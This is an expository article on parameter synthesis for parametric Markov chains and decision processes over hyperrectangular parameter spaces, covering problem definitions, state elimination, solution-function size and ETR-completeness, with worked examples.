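# Parameter synthesis for parametric Markov models over hyperrectangular parameter spaces

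## What a parametric Markov model is and what synthesis asks

A parametric Markov model is a Markov chain or Markov decision process in which some transition probabilities are formulas over unknown parameters rather than fixed numbers. Parameter synthesis means finding the parameter values for which the model meets a requirement, such as "the system fails with probability below one in a million". It is part of probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that uses software to prove quantitative statements about random systems.

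Parameter synthesis is needed because ordinary Markov analysis takes exact probabilities as input, and engineers seldom have them. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) lists component failure rates, packet loss ratios and molecular reaction rates as typical unknowns. Early in a design, a component's failure rate may be left open on purpose so that the analysis can guide the choice of component. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives the example of a circuit built from many unreliable logic gates. The designer wants to know which gate failure rates keep the circuit's failure probability below 3/10, and the useful answer is a map showing which rates meet this bound and which don't.

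### Markov chains, choices and policies

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, an initial state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state. For example, suppose a sender transmits a packet over a lossy channel. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, and the sender gives up after three failures. The states are the first, second and third attempt, "delivered" and "failed".

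A path is a sequence of states, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The reachability probability of a goal is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end when they first reach the goal. The sender has three such paths, so the probability of delivery is $0.9 + 0.1\cdot 0.9 + 0.1^2\cdot 0.9 = 0.999$. A chain with loops can have infinitely many such paths, so one instead solves a system of linear equations in which the value of each state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For a sender that retries forever, the equation is $x = 0.9 + 0.1x$, so $x = 1$.

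A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain with a choice of action in each state. The chosen action determines the probability distribution over the next state. The sender might, for instance, choose between two channels before each attempt. A policy, often called a scheduler or strategy, is a rule that selects the action in each state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so each policy has its own reachability probability. The quantities of interest are the largest and smallest of these probabilities.

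When there is no deadline for reaching the goal, by a classical result some policy that ignores the past and never randomises attains the maximum, and another attains the minimum. This leaves only finitely many candidates, and linear programming finds both values in polynomial time. With a deadline, the policy may need to track how many moves remain. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give the example of a robot that has three moves to reach a goal on a grid of six cells. In one cell, its best move is east if two moves remain and west if only one does.

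### Requirements

A specification puts a threshold on one of these quantities. The basic form, $\mathbb{P}_{<\lambda}(\lozenge T)$, requires the probability of ever reaching the target states $T$ to be below $\lambda$. The comparison may also be $\le$, $\ge$ or $>$, and a variant counts only paths that reach $T$ within $n$ steps. A second kind of specification, $\mathbb{E}_{\le\kappa}(\lozenge T)$, requires an expected reward to be at most $\kappa$. Each state or action carries a number, such as a cost or a waiting time, and the reward is the sum of these numbers until the chain first reaches $T$. If the chain has a positive probability of never reaching $T$, the expected reward is infinite by convention.

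Such requirements are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula attaches a probability threshold to a statement about paths, such as "reach the goal within ten steps and avoid the hazard until then". Formulas can be nested, so the goal in one formula may be "a state from which failure has probability below 1%".

Most of what follows concerns plain reachability. Jansen and colleagues explain that many richer requirements on infinite behaviour reduce to reachability in a larger chain, so this focus is less restrictive than it seems.

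### Parameters, valuations and boxes

Now suppose the channel's quality is unknown. *Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, by Hahn, Han and Zhang, opens with this case, where the packet arrives with probability $x$ and is lost with probability $1-x$. The probability of delivery within three attempts is then $1-(1-x)^3$, which is a function of $x$ rather than a number.

A parametric Markov chain (pMC) has a finite set of states $S$, an initial state, a finite set of parameters $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and a function $\mathcal{P}$ that assigns to each pair of states a polynomial in the parameters, or a quotient of two polynomials. In practice, most of these expressions are as simple as $p$ or $1-p$. A parametric Markov decision process (pMDP) adds a choice of action before each random step. A valuation $v$ assigns a number to every parameter. Substituting these numbers into a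 pMC $\mathcal{D}$ gives an ordinary Markov chain, written $\mathcal{D}[v]$, so one pMC represents an uncountable family of chains.

A valuation is well-defined if every transition probability is non-negative and the probabilities leaving each state add up to one. With transitions $p$ and $1-p$, this means $0\le p\le 1$, so a set of valuations that includes $p = 6/5$ is not well-defined. Some pMCs have no well-defined valuations. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a state with two outgoing transitions, $2-x$ and $-x$, which add up to one only at $x = 1/2$, where the second is negative.

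A region is any set of valuations. Nearly all of this subject uses boxes, that is, hyperrectangles

$$R = [a_1,b_1]\times\dots\times[a_n,b_n],$$

in which each parameter ranges over its own closed interval. The volume of a box is the product of the side lengths. A computer can store a box as $2n$ numbers and halve it along any side, and van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, call boxes a standard assumption of the literature. A box says nothing about which parameter values go together, though. If the engineer knows that $p$ and $q$ always add up to less than one, a single box cannot express it.

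Another recurring condition is that a region be graph-preserving, meaning that the same transitions exist at every valuation in it. With the sender that never gives up, the packet eventually arrives with probability 1 for every $x > 0$, but at $x = 0$ the transition to "delivered" vanishes and the probability drops to 0. A method that analyzes nearby valuations together will go wrong at such a jump. In a graph-preserving region, if a goal has probability 0 at one valuation, it has probability 0 at all of them, and the same holds for probability 1.

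Hahn and colleagues exclude the troublesome valuations because, they argue, an error that never happens or always happens is seldom of interest. One can also treat these valuations separately. If both parameters of a pMC range over $[0,1]$ and the transitions have probabilities $p$, $1-p$, $q$ and $1-q$, the square splits into its interior, four edges and four corners, and the set of transitions stays fixed on each of these nine pieces. With $n$ parameters there are $3^n$ pieces, so the amount of computation grows quickly with $n$.

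### A chain with three steps

The following small pMC, which Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, use as their example, will serve as the running example. From the initial state $s_0$ the chain continues to $s_1$ with probability $p$. From $s_1$ it continues to $s_2$ with probability $1-p$, and from $s_2$ it reaches the goal with probability $q$. Every other step leads to failure. Only one path reaches the goal, so the reachability probability is

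$$f(p,q) = p(1-p)q.$$

A function like $f$ that gives the reachability probability for each valuation is called the solution function of the pMC. Let $p$ range over $[0.3, 0.6]$ and $q$ over $[0.6, 0.7]$. This box is well-defined and graph-preserving, and its volume is $0.3\cdot 0.1 = 0.03$.

The parameter $q$ occurs once, and raising it always increases the probability, so the maximum is at $q = 0.7$. The parameter $p$ occurs at two states, and raising it makes the step out of $s_0$ more likely to succeed and the step out of $s_1$ less likely to succeed. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, strictly inside the interval. The maximum over the box is therefore $0.5\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.7 = 0.175$, at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$. The minimum is $0.3\cdot 0.7\cdot 0.6 = 0.126$, at $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.6$.

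Considered separately, the best value for $s_0$ is $p = 0.6$ and the best for $s_1$ is $p = 0.3$, but no valuation provides both. This coupling between states is the main difficulty in parameter synthesis, and also the reason for using parameters. In an interval Markov chain, a simpler model in which each transition probability may take any value in its own interval, the two steps would vary independently. Junges and colleagues explain in their complexity article why that is often unrealistic. The probability that a coin lands heads may be unknown, for example, but it should not depend on what the person tossing it remembers. When states share parameters, one can no longer optimise state by state. A little calculus is enough to solve this example, but not a model with a million states and dozens of parameters, each of which occurs in thousands of places.

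### Four problems

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a pMC, $R$ a box and $\varphi$ a specification, and write $\mathcal{D}[v]\models\varphi$ if the chain at valuation $v$ satisfies $\varphi$. Jansen and colleagues state the problems as follows.

**Feasibility** is the problem of deciding whether some $v\in R$ satisfies $\mathcal{D}[v]\models\varphi$, and in practice of finding such a $v$. In the running example with "the goal has probability below 0.15", the valuation $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.6$ is a solution because it gives a probability of 0.126. The optimisation version is to find a valuation that maximises or minimises this probability.

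**Region verification** means deciding whether $\mathcal{D}[v]\models\varphi$ for every $v\in R$. The box is accepting if every valuation satisfies $\varphi$ and rejecting if every valuation violates it. The example box is accepting for "below 0.2", because the maximum is 0.175. It is neither accepting nor rejecting for "below 0.15", because it contains valuations that yield 0.126 and 0.175. The property $\varphi$ is feasible in $R$ exactly when $R$ is not accepting for the negation of $\varphi$.

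A box can be left undecided for two reasons. It may contain both good and bad valuations, or its valuations may be all good or all bad but the method could not prove it. The result doesn't show which is the case, so "undecided" here covers both.

**Exact partitioning** is the problem of dividing $R$ into the set $R_+$ of all valuations that satisfy $\varphi$ and the set $R_-$ of all that violate it. When $\varphi$ is "below 0.15", the boundary in the running example is the curve $q = 0.15/(p(1-p))$, and about 26% of the box satisfies $\varphi$. The curve touches the bottom edge of the box, $q = 0.6$, at $p = 0.5$, which is the only valuation on that edge that violates $\varphi$.

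**Approximate partitioning** relaxes this. Given a coverage target $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the problem is to divide $R$ into $R_+$, $R_-$ and a remainder $R_?$ such that every valuation in $R_+$ satisfies $\varphi$, every valuation in $R_-$ violates it, and

$$\mathrm{vol}(R_?) \le (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{vol}(R).$$

Junges and colleagues also require all three parts to be finite unions of boxes. This generally makes some remainder unavoidable, because finitely many boxes cannot follow a curve exactly.

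In the example, two boxes cover 58% of the area. On $[0.3,0.35]\times[0.6,0.65]$ the largest probability is $0.35\cdot 0.65\cdot 0.65\approx 0.148$, so this box is accepting for "below 0.15". On $[0.4,0.6]\times[0.625,0.7]$ the smallest probability is $0.4\cdot 0.6\cdot 0.625 = 0.15$, so this box is rejecting. Covering the rest requires more and smaller boxes, concentrated near the curve.

Users can tolerate undecided boxes if they treat them cautiously, and Hahn and colleagues usually count them as violating the specification. They show such a partition for Zeroconf, a protocol in which a device joining a network picks a random address and asks whether another device already has it. In their setting, it asks up to ten times. One parameter is the probability that no answer comes when the address is taken, and the other is the probability that the address is taken. The requirement is that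 the expected number of requests stays below 11. In the picture, boxes where this holds are white and boxes where it fails are black, with a grey band between them.

### Why testing points is not enough

Testing one valuation is an ordinary model-checking run and takes little compute, but the result holds only for that valuation. The box contains uncountably many valuations, so testing a grid of them leaves the rest unchecked.

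Suppose the requirement is "below 0.174" and we test nine valuations in the example box, with $p$ at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 and $q$ at 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. The largest probability among them is $0.45\cdot 0.55\cdot 0.7 = 0.17325$, so all nine satisfy the requirement. But it is false at $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.7$, where the probability is 0.175. A finer grid would catch this violation, but refinement alone never proves that a requirement holds throughout the box. If the requirement is "strictly below 0.175", exactly one valuation in the box violates it, and on any grid that omits that valuation, all the tests pass. A proof needs a further fact about the function to cover the untested valuations, such as a limit on how steeply it can change between neighbouring valuations.

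A single tested valuation that passes proves feasibility, and one that fails proves that the box is not accepting. Random tests also support a statistical guarantee. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a simple function to sampled results and show that, with a chosen confidence, its error stays within a margin for all but a small fraction of the parameter space. The size of that fraction depends on the sampling distribution, and they state that the guarantee does not extend to each individual valuation without additional verification. The guarantee may well be enough for a design parameter that varies from one manufactured unit to the next, but it clearly isn't enough if an adversary can pick the valuation.

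### When there are choices as well as parameters

In a pMDP, "the valuation satisfies the specification" is ambiguous, because the answer depends on the policy. Junges and colleagues distinguish two readings. Under the demonic reading, a valuation $v$ satisfies $\varphi$ if all policies meet the threshold. This suits choices that belong to an opponent or to an unpredictable environment, and it is how PCTL formulas on MDPs are normally read. Under the angelic reading it is enough that some policy meets the threshold, which suits choices that belong to the designer. A box is accepting if each of its valuations satisfies $\varphi$ in the chosen reading:

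$$\text{demonic: } \forall v\in R\ \ \forall\sigma:\ \mathcal{M}[v]^\sigma\models\varphi \qquad\qquad \text{angelic: } \forall v\in R\ \ \exists\sigma:\ \mathcal{M}[v]^\sigma\models\varphi$$

Here $\mathcal{M}[v]^\sigma$ is the Markov chain that results from the pMDP $\mathcal{M}$ under valuation $v$ and policy $\sigma$.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In the angelic reading the valuation comes first, so the policy may depend on it. Suppose a sender must commit at the start to one of two channels. Channel A allows one attempt to deliver a packet, which succeeds with probability $x$. Channel B allows two attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $1-x$, so it delivers the packet with probability $1-x^2$. Let $x$ range over $[0.1,0.9]$ and require delivery with probability at least 0.6.

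In the angelic reading, the whole interval is accepting. The sender takes B when $x$ is small and A when $x$ is large, and even at the worst point, $x\approx 0.618$, where the two are equally good, delivery has probability 0.618. In the demonic reading, only the values from $x = 0.6$ to $x\approx 0.632$ are accepting, because both channels have to be good enough at once. No single policy works for the whole interval, not even one that picks the channel at random with fixed odds, because the sender must use mostly B at $x = 0.1$ and mostly A at $x = 0.9$.

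The highest achievable probability in this example is the larger of $x$ and $1-x^2$, which has a kink where the best policy changes. Piecewise functions like this are typical of pMDPs, and a larger model can have a great many pieces.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, state the angelic reading with quantifiers that appear reversed: they require one parametric strategy, a function that maps a valuation and a state to an action. For finite models the two formulations are equivalent, since such a function gives one policy for each valuation. Requiring a single policy for all valuations, chosen without knowing $v$, is a stronger condition and a separate problem. Van de Glind and colleagues call that relation "robust".

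A box is rejecting in the angelic reading if every policy violates the threshold at every valuation in the box. Proving that a box is rejecting in one reading therefore means proving the negated specification in the other. If the sender's requirement rises to 0.7, the box $[0.55, 0.69]$ is rejecting. The proof needs a bound for each channel, since channel A delivers with probability at most 0.69 in this box and channel B with at most 0.6975.

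## Writing the probability as a formula in the parameters

The most direct way to analyse a pMC over a whole box is to compute its solution function. Computing it took one line for the three-step chain, where a single path leads to the goal. Chains with loops or many paths need an algorithm.

Deriving the formula can be worth the effort because it can be reused to answer many questions. In *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a currency-trading program that asks one web service for exchange rates and turns to a second if the first is busy. If the services respond with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the program gets its rates with probability $p_1+(1-p_1)p_2$. If this must be at least 0.99 and the first provider guarantees $p_1\ge 0.95$, it is enough for the second service to respond with probability $(0.99-0.95)/(1-0.95)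 = 0.8$. Evaluating such a formula is fast enough for a running system to recheck its requirements when conditions change, and the derivatives show which parameters affect the probability most. For synthesis, the inequality $f(v)<\lambda$ describes the accepting valuations exactly, but proving that it holds throughout a box is a separate problem.

### Solving the equations with symbols

The equations are the same as for an ordinary Markov chain, except that the transition probabilities are polynomials. A target has value 1, and a state that cannot reach a target has value 0. These zero states are the same throughout a graph-preserving region, so one system of equations covers the whole region. Solving it takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the result is a rational function, meaning a quotient of two polynomials.

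Jansen and colleagues work through a small chain with a loop. From the initial state $s_1$ the chain moves to $s_2$ with probability $x$ and otherwise fails. From $s_2$ it returns to $s_1$ with probability $y$ and otherwise reaches the goal. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of reaching the goal from $s_1$ and $s_2$, the equations are

$$p_1 = x\,p_2, \qquad p_2 = y\,p_1 + (1-y).$$

Substituting the second into the first gives $p_1 = xy\,p_1 + x(1-y)$, and therefore

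$$p_1 = \frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

We can check this by adding up the probabilities of the paths. The chain goes round the loop zero or more times, with probability $xy$ per round, and then exits with probability $x(1-y)$. These probabilities form a geometric series, $x(1-y)\,(1+xy+(xy)^2+\dots)$, which sums to this value.

The formula fails at $x=y=1$, where it becomes $0/0$. There the chain cycles forever, so the probability is 0, but for $x=1$ and any $y<1$ the probability is 1. The graph-preserving condition rules out such jumps.

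### State elimination

State elimination solves the same equations by removing intermediate states from the chain one at a time. Each removal preserves the reachability probability, and the procedure ends when every remaining transition goes directly from the initial state to the goal or to failure. Junges and colleagues reduce the procedure to two operations.

The first adds shortcuts past a state $s$ that has no transition to itself. For every predecessor $u$ and every successor $t$ of $s$, set

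$$\mathcal{P}(u,t) := \mathcal{P}(u,t) + \mathcal{P}(u,s)\cdot\mathcal{P}(s,t).$$

The added term is the probability of going from $u$ to $t$ through $s$. Once all predecessors of $s$ have their shortcuts, the transitions into $s$ are no longer needed, and the algorithm deletes $s$.

The second operation removes a self-loop at a state $s$ with $\mathcal{P}(s,s)<1$ and divides the probability of each other transition out of $s$ by $1-\mathcal{P}(s,s)$. The chain eventually leaves $s$ with probability 1, so only the proportions among the other transitions matter. If the transition probabilities are polynomials, this is the only step that creates denominators, so the solution function of a chain without loops is a polynomial.

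In the looping chain, removing $s_2$ creates a transition from $s_1$ to the goal with probability $x(1-y)$ and a self-loop at $s_1$ with probability $xy$. The transition from $s_1$ to failure keeps its probability $1-x$. Removing the self-loop and dividing the other two probabilities by $1-xy$ gives $x(1-y)/(1-xy)$ for the goal and $(1-x)/(1-xy)$ for failure, which add up to one. In the three-step chain, removing $s_1$ produces a transition with probability $p(1-p)$, and removing $s_2$ changes this to $p(1-p)q$.

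The procedure also handles expected rewards by passing the reward of each removed state back to its predecessors. For requirements with a deadline of $n$ steps, multiplying by the transition matrix $n$ times is better.

### From regular expressions to fraction-free elimination

Daws (2004) derived the method from automata theory. A standard algorithm converts a finite automaton into a regular expression that describes all the paths the automaton accepts. For the looping chain, this gives $(xy)^*\,x(1-y)$, meaning any number of rounds followed by an exit. Replacing concatenation with multiplication, choice with addition, and the repetition $a^*$ with $1/(1-a)$ then gives the solution function.

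Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, observe that state elimination is nearly the same as Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, applied to rational functions instead of numbers. State elimination has the advantage of discarding a state once no transitions lead to it, since only the initial state's probability is needed.

Without simplification, the numerators and denominators of the fractions can become exponentially large. The tool PARAM therefore cancels common factors after every step, which makes the computation polynomial when there is one parameter. With two or more, finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials is itself slow. Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, reduces this work by caching results and keeping polynomials partly factored. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains*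 (2018) describes another remedy, storing the functions as graphs in which a repeated subexpression appears only once.

Fraction-free Gaussian elimination needs no common divisors at all. Its simplest form clears an entry by cross-multiplying two rows, which avoids fractions but doubles the degree of the polynomials at each step. A refinement that probably goes back to the mathematician Camille Jordan (1838–1922) also divides by the diagonal entry used in the previous step:

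$$a_{ij} := \frac{a_{mm}\,a_{ij} - a_{im}\,a_{mj}}{a_{m-1,m-1}}.$$

This division never leaves a remainder. If the original entries have degree at most $d$, the entries after $m$ steps have degree at most $(m+1)d$, so the degree grows linearly rather than exponentially.

Hutschenreiter and colleagues built this method into Storm and compared it with Storm's two existing solvers. On a chain with five states, transitions between all of them and 30 parameters, the new solver took 2 seconds, while the others took 42 and 44. With six states and 42 parameters, it took 221 seconds, and both existing solvers reached the 30-minute limit. With seven states, all three timed out. But on a model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, with 25,103 equations and two parameters, the existing solvers finished in under three minutes and the new one timed out. The new solver's implementation was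 basic and stored every zero in the matrix, which is very inefficient when most entries are zero, so the comparison on large models is weak evidence about the method itself.

### Why the order of elimination matters

Every elimination order gives the same function, but the amount of work depends heavily on the order. Suppose the initial state leads to 100 states, all of which lead to one hub, and the hub leads to 100 further states, all of which lead to the goal. Removing the hub first creates $100\cdot 100 = 10{,}000$ shortcuts. If we remove the first 100 states before the hub, their shortcuts merge into a single transition from the initial state to the hub. Removing the other 100 states before the hub likewise leaves a single transition from the hub to the goal.

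Choosing the best order in which to remove states is NP-hard for the related problem of finding the shortest regular expression, even for automata without loops. In a pMC, the computation needed for each removal also depends on how complicated the polynomials have become. Tools therefore use rules of thumb, such as first removing states with few incoming transitions, or those with the simplest transition functions.

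Junges and colleagues ran nine elimination methods, each with and without a first step that merges equivalent states, for a total of 18 configurations. One test was Herman's protocol, in which processes arranged in a ring pass tokens at random until only one token is left. With seven processes, the model has 129 states and one parameter, and the final function has only 29 terms in the numerator and 30 in the denominator. Eleven configurations found it, most within a second, and the other seven failed to finish in an hour. The only configuration that solved all the test models repeatedly re-ranked the states by the complexity of their current transition functions.

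### Splitting the chain into fragments

Another way to control growth is to avoid assembling the full formula. Fang and colleagues modelled a larger trading system with six operations, such as watching the market or placing an order. The model has 29 states and 58 transitions, but also 29 parameters, and an hour was not enough for Storm or PRISM, another leading model checker, to compute the formula for the probability of success.

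One method divides the chain into fragments. A fragment is a set of states with a single entrance, and its exit states may lead only out of the fragment or back to the entrance. For each fragment, the method computes the probabilities of reaching the exits from the entrance. It then replaces the fragment with one state and analyses the smaller chain. The result is a list of short formulas that refer to one another, which a computer can evaluate without multiplying them out.

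The trading system is well suited to this. Each operation calls a service that succeeds with probability $a$. After a failure, the program retries with probability $r$ and otherwise switches to a second service, which works the same way with its own two parameters. The first service therefore succeeds before the switch with probability $A = a/(1-r(1-a))$. If $B$ is the corresponding probability for the second service, the operation succeeds with probability $A+(1-A)B$. Six such expressions can replace 24 of the 29 states.

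Earlier tools split chains into strongly connected components, maximal sets of states that can all reach one another. Fragments are more flexible because one fragment can contain several components or only part of one. If a group of states is not a fragment, the algorithm can often restructure the graph to make it one, but this fails when every state in the group leads to every other. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) extend the method in *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking*. Their version adds expected rewards and passes a model straight to Storm when a quick test suggests that splitting is unnecessary. Jansen and colleagues report that the fragment approach can be several orders of magnitude faster.

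### How large the formula becomes

No algorithm can keep the multiplied-out formula small in every case. Consider a chain of $n$ steps in which step $i$ succeeds with probability $1-x_i$ and otherwise leads to failure. Its solution function is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-x_i).$$

For $n=2$ this is $1-x_1-x_2+x_1x_2$, and in general it has $2^n$ terms, one for each subset of the parameters. With 30 parameters, the chain has only 32 states, but the expanded polynomial has more than a billion terms. The factored form is tiny, so the explosion here comes from expanding the product, but most solution functions do not factor so neatly.

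Hutschenreiter and colleagues used a similar family to refute an earlier claim by Lanotte and co-authors that these sums of terms can be computed in polynomial time for any number of parameters. Hutschenreiter and colleagues' bound for fraction-free elimination has the form $\mathrm{poly}(n,d)^k$, with $n$ states, transition polynomials of degree at most $d$, and $k$ parameters. The computation is exponential in the number of parameters, but polynomial in the number of states once $k$ is fixed. For example, a polynomial of degree 200 has at most 20,301 terms in two variables, but can have about $10^{28}$ in 20 variables. If the parameters occur only in the rewards and all transition probabilities are known numbers, the computation takes polynomial time for any number of parameters.

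The measured sizes are often far below these limits. The first four rows of the table give the best time among the configurations that Junges and colleagues tried, with a one-hour limit. The last row gives a result from Jansen and colleagues.

| Model | States | Parameters | Terms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman's protocol, 7 processes | 129 | 1 | 29 over 30 | 0.4 s |
| Wireless network scheduling | 392 | 52 | 1,377 | 0.1 s |
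| Circuit of unreliable gates | 384,772 | 2 | 4,640 | 88 s |
| Larger version of the circuit | 1,697,732 | 2 | 10,260 | 3,031 s |
| win95pts | 76 random variables | 200 | about 7.5 million | about 400 s |

Merging equivalent states shrinks the first circuit model to 288,102 states. Thirteen of the 18 configurations solved it, in a median of 245 seconds, but only one solved the larger version. The last model, win95pts, is a Bayesian network, a set of random variables in which the distribution of each depends on the values of certain others. Its 200 parameters are spread across the network, and no term has a degree above 16.

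The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to solve. The scheduling model has 52 parameters and takes a tenth of a second, while two solvers failed on the six-state chain with 42, where every parameter interacts with every other through loops.

*Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025) presents another way to shrink the chain beforehand, an algorithm that collapses equivalent states. In one family of test chains, $4n^2+3$ states fall into $2n+3$ classes, so for $n=10$ there are 23 classes instead of 403 states. The experiments use the smaller chains to bound the probability or test whether it rises steadily with a parameter, so they do not measure the effect on computing the full formula.

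### Why a pMDP has no single formula

In a pMDP, under each deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, the probability is a rational function of the parameters. The maximum probability at each valuation is the largest value of these functions, as with the sender's two channels.

Chi and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that has to recover from a fault. The service admits a request with probability $p$ and then chooses between repairing the fault locally and migrating the request to a backup. Repair succeeds with probability $q$ and sends the request back to the start with probability $p(1-q)$. Migration succeeds with probability $p(1-q)$ and sends it back with probability $q(1-p)$. In all other cases the request fails. Solving the equations for each choice gives

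$$f_{\text{repair}} = \frac{pq}{1-p^2+p^2q}, \qquad f_{\text{migrate}} = \frac{p^2(1-q)}{1-pq+p^2q}.$$

At $p=0.7$ and $q=0.2$, migration succeeds with probability 0.409 and repair with probability 0.230. If $q$ rises to 0.6 with $p$ unchanged, repair is better, with probability 0.522 against 0.224 for migration. The two probabilities are equal at $q\approx 0.337$. As $p$ varies, these points of equality form a curve that divides the parameter space into a region where repair is better and a region where migration is better.

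No single rational function equals the maximum on both sides of this curve. Such a function would equal $f_{\text{repair}}$ on one side and $f_{\text{migrate}}$ on the other. Since two rational functions that agree on an open region are identical, $f_{\text{repair}}$ and $f_{\text{migrate}}$ would then have to be the same function, which they are not.

An exact description therefore needs a formula for each piece and the boundaries between the pieces. The main obstacle is the number of candidate policies, since a model with 30 states and two actions in each already has $2^{30}$. Junges and colleagues left their only pMDP, a file-transfer protocol, out of the solution-function experiments because it has far too many policies, and they consider computing one function per policy of little practical relevance. Chi and colleagues avoid the pieces by fitting a polynomial to samples. Hahn, Han and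 Zhang keep exact functions but divide the parameter space into boxes on which a single policy remains optimal, so each box needs only one rational function.

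## How hard the problem is, and exact checks by constraint solving

An exact check of a box has to settle a polynomial inequality at uncountably many valuations. The standard yardstick for such questions is the existential theory of the reals (ETR), the set of true sentences of the form

$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n:\ F(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where the variables are real numbers and $F$ joins polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, $\exists x: x^2=2$ is true and $\exists x: x^2+1<0$ is false. A decision problem belongs to the complexity class ETR, also written $\exists\mathbb{R}$, if a polynomial-time translation turns its instances into such sentences. It is ETR-complete if, in addition, every problem in the class translates into it. As Jansen and colleagues note, deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root is already as hard as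 anything in ETR.

ETR contains NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. This is because an equation such as $x(1-x)=0$ forces $x$ to be 0 or 1 and so can express a yes-or-no choice. ETR is in turn contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows whether ETR is strictly larger than NP. A solution can't always serve as a short certificate, because it may be irrational or too long to write down. For example, the equations $y_1=4$, $y_2=y_1^2$, $y_3=y_2^2$ and so on take one short line each, but $y_{40}$ has more than a trillion binary digits.

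### From a chain to polynomial constraints

Feasibility translates into ETR almost directly. Take the three-step chain with its box $[0.3,0.6]\times[0.6,0.7]$, and ask whether some valuation reaches the goal with probability at least 0.15. With one variable $z_i$ for the probability of reaching the goal from state $s_i$, the constraints are

$$0.3\le p\le 0.6,\quad 0.6\le q\le 0.7,\quad z_2=q,\quad z_1=(1-p)\,z_2,\quad z_0=p\,z_1,\quad z_0\ge 0.15.$$

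One solution is $p=0.5$, $q=0.7$, $z_2=0.7$, $z_1=0.35$, $z_0=0.175$. The equations are nonlinear because terms such as $p\,z_1$ multiply two unknowns. In an ordinary Markov chain, $p$ would be a known number and the equations would be linear. The number of constraints grows linearly with the size of the chain, so feasibility is in ETR.

If the region is not graph-preserving, these equations can have false solutions. At $x=y=1$, the looping chain from the previous section gives $z_1=z_2$ and $z_2=z_1$, which hold whenever the two values are equal, although the true probability is 0. In their complexity article, Junges and colleagues therefore add a rank for each state. A state counts as able to reach the goal only if it has a transition of positive probability to a lower-ranked state that can also reach it. At $x=y=1$, each of the two states would need a lower rank than the other, so neither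 counts as able to reach the goal, and a further constraint sets both probabilities to 0.

The constraints for a pMDP are written per action, so the formula grows with the number of state-action pairs rather than with the exponential number of policies. To check whether some valuation and some policy meet the threshold, the formula requires $z_s$ to equal the value of at least one action at $s$. If all policies must keep the probability below a threshold, it requires $z_s$ to be at least the value of every action at $s$.

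### From a polynomial to a chain

The reverse translation shows that feasibility is as hard as ETR itself. Suppose we want to know whether some $x$ and $y$ in $[0,1]$ satisfy

$$-2x^2y+y\ \ge\ \tfrac12.$$

The obstacle is the negative coefficient, since a probability cannot be negative. To remove it, imagine tossing three coins in a row that land heads with probabilities $y$, $x$ and $x$. The probability that they do not all land heads is $1-x^2y$. We can also get it by adding up the cases in which the first tails comes on the first, second or third toss:

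$$1-x^2y=(1-y)+(1-x)y+(1-x)xy.$$

Doubling this identity and substituting it for $-2x^2y$ turns the inequality into

$$2(1-x)xy+2(1-x)y+2(1-y)+y\ \ge\ \tfrac52.$$

All coefficients are now positive, and they add up to 7. Dividing by 8 makes them add up to less than one:

$$\tfrac28(1-x)xy+\tfrac28(1-x)y+\tfrac28(1-y)+\tfrac18y\ \ge\ \tfrac5{16}.$$

The left side is the solution function of a small pMC. From the initial state, the chain enters one of four branches with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and fails immediately with the remaining 1/8. Each branch has one step for each factor, so the first has three steps, with success probabilities $1-x$, $x$ and $y$. If any step fails, the chain fails. The chain reaches the goal with probability at least 5/16 exactly when $x$ and $y$ solve the original inequality. At $x=0$, $y=1$, for example, the polynomial equals 1 and the chain succeeds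 with probability 3/8. At $x=1/2$, $y=1$, the polynomial and the success probability equal their respective thresholds.

The same steps work for any polynomial $f$ and give a chain with solution function $(f+A)/B$ for suitable constants $A$ and $B$. Junges and colleagues take this construction, which runs in polynomial time, from earlier work by Chonev. To prove hardness, they start from systems of quadratic equations. Adding the squares of the equations gives a non-negative polynomial of degree four, which is at most 0 exactly where all the equations hold.

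Feasibility with a threshold "at least" or "at most" is therefore ETR-complete, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists it in its catalogue of such problems. The proof uses only chains without loops, whose transitions are labelled with constants, $x$ or $1-x$. Requiring graph-preserving valuations does not make the problem easier. Restricting regions to boxes does not make it easier either, because the proof already uses the unit cube $[0,1]^n$. If transitions may be labelled with arbitrary polynomials, even finding a well-defined valuation is ETR-hard, because a state whose only transition has probability $f$ is well-defined exactly where $f=1$.

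Heck and colleagues state that region verification is co-ETR-complete because it is the complement of feasibility. A violating valuation refutes the claim that a box is accepting, but no one knows a general way to give a short proof that the claim is true.

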